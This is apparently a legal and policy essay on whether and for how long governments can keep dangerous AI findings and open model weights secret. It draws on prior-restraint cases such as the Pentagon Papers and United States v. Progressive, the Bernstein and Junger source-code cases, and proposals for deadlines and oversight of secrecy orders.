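The estimate also has to treat digital signatures and encryption separately. A digital signature proves that a message or a software update is genuine. If a bank replaces its signature system before the attack becomes known, an attacker has little left to forge. Encryption keeps information private, and replacing it protects only what people send afterwards. If the attack works on the encryption a hospital used in 2025, a foreign agency that recorded the hospital's traffic that year could read it whenever it learned the method.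 Keeping the finding secret may therefore give people time to repair signature systems completely, but it only delays the exposure of encrypted data that someone has already copied.

Publishing the method would speed up some repairs, because managers fund them faster when the danger is plain. The decision should therefore depend on whether more systems would be repaired before attackers get the method if the companies publish it or keep it secret. For the first few months, secrecy looks better, because hardly anyone can replace their cryptography that quickly. After that, Schneier's argument gets stronger each month, because others are more likely to have found the method and operators still don't know what to repair first.

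On this evidence, withholding the methods in December was justified, but withholding the names of the affected systems is harder to defend once the main operators have had time to respond. The companies could review the decision every three months or so, and sooner if anyone else seems close to the same result.

### What a long secret would mean for open models

Besides protecting the mathematics itself, OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened security around their models, because anyone with a model that can find the weaknesses may be able to find them again. The new safeguards work only while the companies control the models, so developers of an open model with the same ability couldn't keep the secret this way.

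A dangerous finding may stay secret for a few months if open models can't yet rediscover it. To keep it secret until 2030, the government would have to stop every model capable of rediscovering it from being published for about four years, which would again raise the problem of treating open and closed developers fairly. It would also need Chinese developers to withhold such models. An official who can't promise all of that should plan for the secret to last months and put most of the effort into repairs.

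## Court challenges, outside review and ending secrecy

Suppose the company with the hospital model plans to post its weights on Friday, and the government finds out on Wednesday and asks a federal judge to forbid the upload. That order would be a prior restraint, which forbids speech before it is published. American judges are more reluctant to grant these than almost any other limit on speech, and they usually prefer to let people publish and face the consequences in court. But punishing the company afterwards would not get the weights back, so the government would have a strong reason to seek a prior restraint anyway.

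### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Nixon administration sued to stop the *Times* and then the *Washington Post* from publishing them. Four days after hearing arguments, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The Court wrote that there is a "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint and that the government had not overcome it.

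All nine U.S. Supreme Court justices wrote separate opinions, so the case left no single test. The test people usually quote comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which Byron White joined. Stewart believed the government was right about some of the documents, but he voted to allow publication because he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Hugo Black objected to every moment that the orders against the newspapers had lasted. But according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2023), even the lawyer for the *Times* said yes when Stewart asked whether a court could stop a publication that would obviously and immediately cause the deaths of a hundred American soldiers.

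The government had classified the Pentagon Papers years earlier, but Mark and Scher point out that this didn't stop the *Times* from printing them. Officials still had to persuade a judge to block publication. The government would face the same problem under a new law classifying AI research whenever a developer with no duty of secrecy decided to publish. People who have signed secrecy agreements are in a weaker legal position. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he hadn't submitted for review.

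### United States v. Progressive

Eight years after the Pentagon Papers, the government won a court order blocking publication. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, had commissioned freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no security clearance. Over six months he collected public information, visited weapons plants and interviewed employees with the Energy Department's permission. From this he worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb.

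An MIT professor who had seen a draft urged the editors not to publish it, and when they refused, he sent it to the Energy Department. The editors then sent the department a final draft for comment. Officials told them it contained Restricted Data, nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act makes secret no matter who produces it. On 8 March 1979 the government asked for a temporary order blocking publication, and Judge Robert Warren granted it the next day.

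The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. A scientist at a government laboratory swore that any competent physicist could derive the design from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. The government replied that the danger came from combining ideas that nobody had published together. Its main witness, the Nobel laureate Hans Bethe, swore that the public literature did not reveal the design.

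In late March the judge extended the ban. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, concluded that the article contained ideas he could not find in public sources. He accepted that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the weapon sooner. He also relied on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, which no later court could put right.

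The judge based this decision on written statements. He rejected a proposal to appoint independent experts because he thought they would only add more opinions, and instead offered the two sides a panel of five mediators. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because they would have had to sign nondisclosure agreements. Their lawyers accepted clearances, so they couldn't tell their clients what was in the secret evidence.

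The secret came out despite the ban. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with details of hydrogen bomb design on the library shelves at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. The government said someone had declassified it by mistake, and in June Warren refused to lift the ban. Scientists at another government laboratory complained to a senator that officials' sworn statements had confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct. Then Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, wrote a letter to another senator describing what he had deduced from public sources. The government got an order stopping a student newspaper in California from printing Hansen's letter, but a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it on 16 September.

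The government dropped the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in a one-word ruling, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Morland's article appeared in November, and a year later the Justice Department said it would not prosecute anyone. No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, so it does not bind other judges.

### Applying the two cases to model weights

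The government's lawyer would rely on Warren's ruling, and the hospital company would rely on the Pentagon Papers. The company has the stronger case. Warren's "most vital difference" between the two cases was that the Atomic Energy Act specifically forbids disclosing nuclear secrets and lets the government ask for an order. Congress has passed nothing similar for software attacks or pathogens. Before granting a preliminary order, a judge must find that the government is reasonably likely to win, and it is hard to see how the government could win unless the upload would break a law.

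The government would have a stronger case against a model that gives users a working nuclear design. Zhang and Henderson note that Warren seemed to assume the Act's "reason to believe" requirement was met once he had decided the information was dangerous. If other judges did the same, a developer's good intentions in releasing a model openly would be little defence.

Showing that the harm is certain and immediate would also be difficult. Officials could say that criminals would use the hospital model for attacks, but probably not which attacks or when. That falls well short of Stewart's test, though it might satisfy Warren, who acted on what the article "could possibly" do. But Warren's argument about the disparity of risk is too broad, since it would let anyone who can describe a terrible enough catastrophe win, however unlikely it is. A judge should also ask how probable the harm is and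 how much the order would reduce it. The order may hardly reduce the harm if people can already download a model that is nearly as good.

The government's best case would be narrow. If independent testers had shown that the model could break into hospital systems that no public model could, and the makers of the hospitals' software needed six weeks to repair it, a judge might well delay the upload for six weeks. Even then, foreign intelligence services would learn from the lawsuit which model was worth stealing, much as the government confirmed Morland's design through its own statements.

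### What Bernstein and Junger decided

No court has ruled on whether weights are speech. If they aren't, the government doesn't have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard. The nearest cases are about source code, the text programmers write to create a program.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, along with a paper explaining it. American export rules treated encryption software as a weapon, so he needed a licence. A trial judge agreed with him that source code is speech. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also agreed, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion with too little court review.

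That ruling is not binding, though it is often cited as settled law. Later in 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. Mark and Scher correctly say that the ruling isn't binding, but they attribute this to the government dropping the case.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. He lost in the trial court, but in 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back for review under the new export rules, without deciding whether the old ones were constitutional.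 The ruling still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

Developers have mostly lost since then. Mark and Scher list cases in which courts upheld a ban on software for getting around copy protection, an indictment for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, and limits on files for 3D-printed guns. Some judges accepted that code could be speech and others left the question open, but they all thought the government had good enough reasons to regulate what the code did.

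### Whether weights are speech

Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers write training code in a language such as Python and read and discuss each other's versions, as Bernstein's colleagues did with Snuffle, but nobody discusses a trillion weights one by one. Because the weights control what a machine does, Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect.

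Mark and Scher's conclusion about algorithms seems right, but their conclusion about weights is less secure. The Ninth Circuit panel expressly left object code undecided because Snuffle didn't involve any. It also doesn't matter much that people can't read the weights, since a digital recording of a speech is unreadable without a machine and the First Amendment still covers it. A better argument for Mark and Scher is that the recording contains words somebody chose, while nobody has chosen most of what a model will write.

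Researchers also publish weights so that others can check their claims and study how a model works, which is closer to Bernstein's situation than Mark and Scher allow. Mark and Scher do expect courts to protect text that people produce with AI, as an amplified form of human speech. If so, banning the weights restricts the means of producing protected speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers, although paper and ink are not themselves speech. A court might therefore give weights some protection and still let the government restrict an unusually dangerous model.

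The legal test also depends on the form of the restriction. Mark and Scher call an order or law that forbids publishing research a "classic" prior restraint, which would have to meet something like Stewart's test. They consider a licence requirement for releasing a model a milder, "administrative" restraint. Courts can accept such a requirement if the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, the developer can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. If a judge decided that the requirement restricted particular content, the government would also have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

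Mark and Scher think preventing terrorism would qualify. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Court stressed that the ban covered only help given to those groups or in coordination with them, and that people could still speak independently. A developer who posts weights publicly isn't coordinating with anyone.

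On this account, the government could restrict weights more easily than research papers. That fits the risks fairly well, since anyone with the weights has a finished capability, while most readers of a paper couldn't afford to train the model. But the milder category suits closed developers better than open ones, because open developers can't repair a filter and apply again. A refusal may amount to a ban for them, unless a judge accepts the government's likely argument that they can still write about the model and sell gated access to it.

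### Authority from Congress

A restriction that respects free speech can still fail if no statute allows it. Under the major questions doctrine, agencies need clear permission from Congress for their most important decisions. The Supreme Court used this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to strike down a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that existing powers won't support general controls on AI models. The Defense Production Act, for example, is meant to secure supplies for the country's defence, not to stop a company from giving something away.

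They may be too confident about this in national security cases. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. The Commerce Department would surely quote him to defend an order like the one it sent Anthropic in June. But he was writing only for himself, and a permanent ban on publishing models within the United States looks less like foreign policy than an export control does.

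A new statute could also reduce delay. According to Mark and Scher, a major regulation can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public comment, and up to 90 more days in a final review. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. By available estimates, open models catch up with closed ones in roughly four to seven months, so a rule aimed at a particular model could be out of date when it took effect. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. Congress could instead write the general trigger into the statute and let the agency update only the tests, which would keep public comment for the part that matters most.

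### Safeguards against too much secrecy

Agencies often keep more secret than they need to, even when the law allows the secrecy. Erwin Griswold, who argued the Pentagon Papers case for the government, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the papers' publication. An official who has to write down what harm a disclosure would cause, and how, is more likely to notice when there isn't any. The agency should give the developer these reasons with only the sensitive details removed. Commerce didn't explain in its June letter why the letter covered those two Anthropic models, so the company had to guess what would satisfy the department.

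Some of the explanation should be public. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release its unpublished framework for reviewing models. The group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. The White House didn't respond to CBS's repeated requests for comment, so some of its reasons for confidentiality have to be inferred. It has an interest in keeping the test tasks secret and protecting the trade secrets of companies that submit models, but it could do both by redacting passages. The rules for choosing who gets early access to a model don't need to be secret. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for these "trusted partners".

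Officials also need a deadline, because temporary secrecy tends to last. The order against *The Progressive* was preliminary, yet it stayed in force for about six months, partly because the magazine's lawyers had given up the right to a faster appeal. If officials had 30 days to decide on a release, the developer should be free to publish after that unless a judge had granted more time. Otherwise, an agency could block an open model by not answering.

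Someone outside the agency has to check its claims. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said releasing it would endanger secret equipment, and the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report, though a reviewer with a security clearance could have read it in an afternoon. A victim's daughter found the declassified report almost fifty years later. It described the failures that led to the crash and revealed very little about the equipment.

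The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists suggests for AI testing depend on the agencies, so in a court case the judge should choose the experts. Warren could have done this in 1979, when the two sides disagreed about a technical question that an independent physicist could have helped him with.

The developer should also be able to appeal to people who didn't make the decision. The federal panel that hears classification appeals has at least partly overruled agencies on most of the documents it has decided. This shows that agencies make many mistakes, though not that most secrets are unnecessary, because people probably appeal the most doubtful decisions. Appeals to the panel have often taken years, but an appeal about an AI model must be decided within weeks to be useful.

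Safety researchers need access because secrecy can keep errors from being corrected. After a Soviet nuclear test in August 1953, newspapers announced that the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb. It was a more limited design, but secrecy kept the American scientists who knew this from telling the public. Errors about a classified AI test could easily go uncorrected in the same way. If officials overstate a model's danger, nobody outside can correct them, and if they miss a danger, the researchers most likely to find it can't examine the model. Approved researchers should be able to examine the model and publish their conclusions without describing how to carry out an attack.

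Employees sometimes see a problem before any reviewer does. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, took his concerns about a wasteful surveillance programme to the Defense Department's inspector general and to Congress, and later spoke to a reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. A former head of the office that oversees classification said one of the documents in the case should never have been classified. A secrecy rule for AI should let staff at companies and agencies take classified concerns to an inspector general or a congressional committee without losing their jobs or clearances, though it needn't let them publish a dangerous method.

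Those committees can't do much if they don't know what the agency is doing. In 1978 Representative Ronald Dellums, at Morland's request, sent the Energy Department questions about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions. Congress should get regular reports on how many orders officials have issued, how long each has lasted, and how many applied to open and to closed models, with the details in a classified annex. The numbers can be public, just as the Patent Office already discloses how many inventions are under secrecy orders without saying what they are.

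Finally, the secrecy has to end automatically. The CIA kept recipes for invisible ink from the First World War secret until 2011. The current classification order normally sets an end date within ten years, which is still far too long for most AI findings if others are likely to rediscover them within months. Ninety days would be a better starting point for a software flaw or an attack method, though a nuclear design could justify much longer.

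Renewing a secrecy order should require new evidence. The government rescinds so few invention secrecy orders that their yearly renewal seems to have become routine. An order against an open model should also lapse once anyone can download a comparable model, because the order then mostly restricts the developer who obeyed it.
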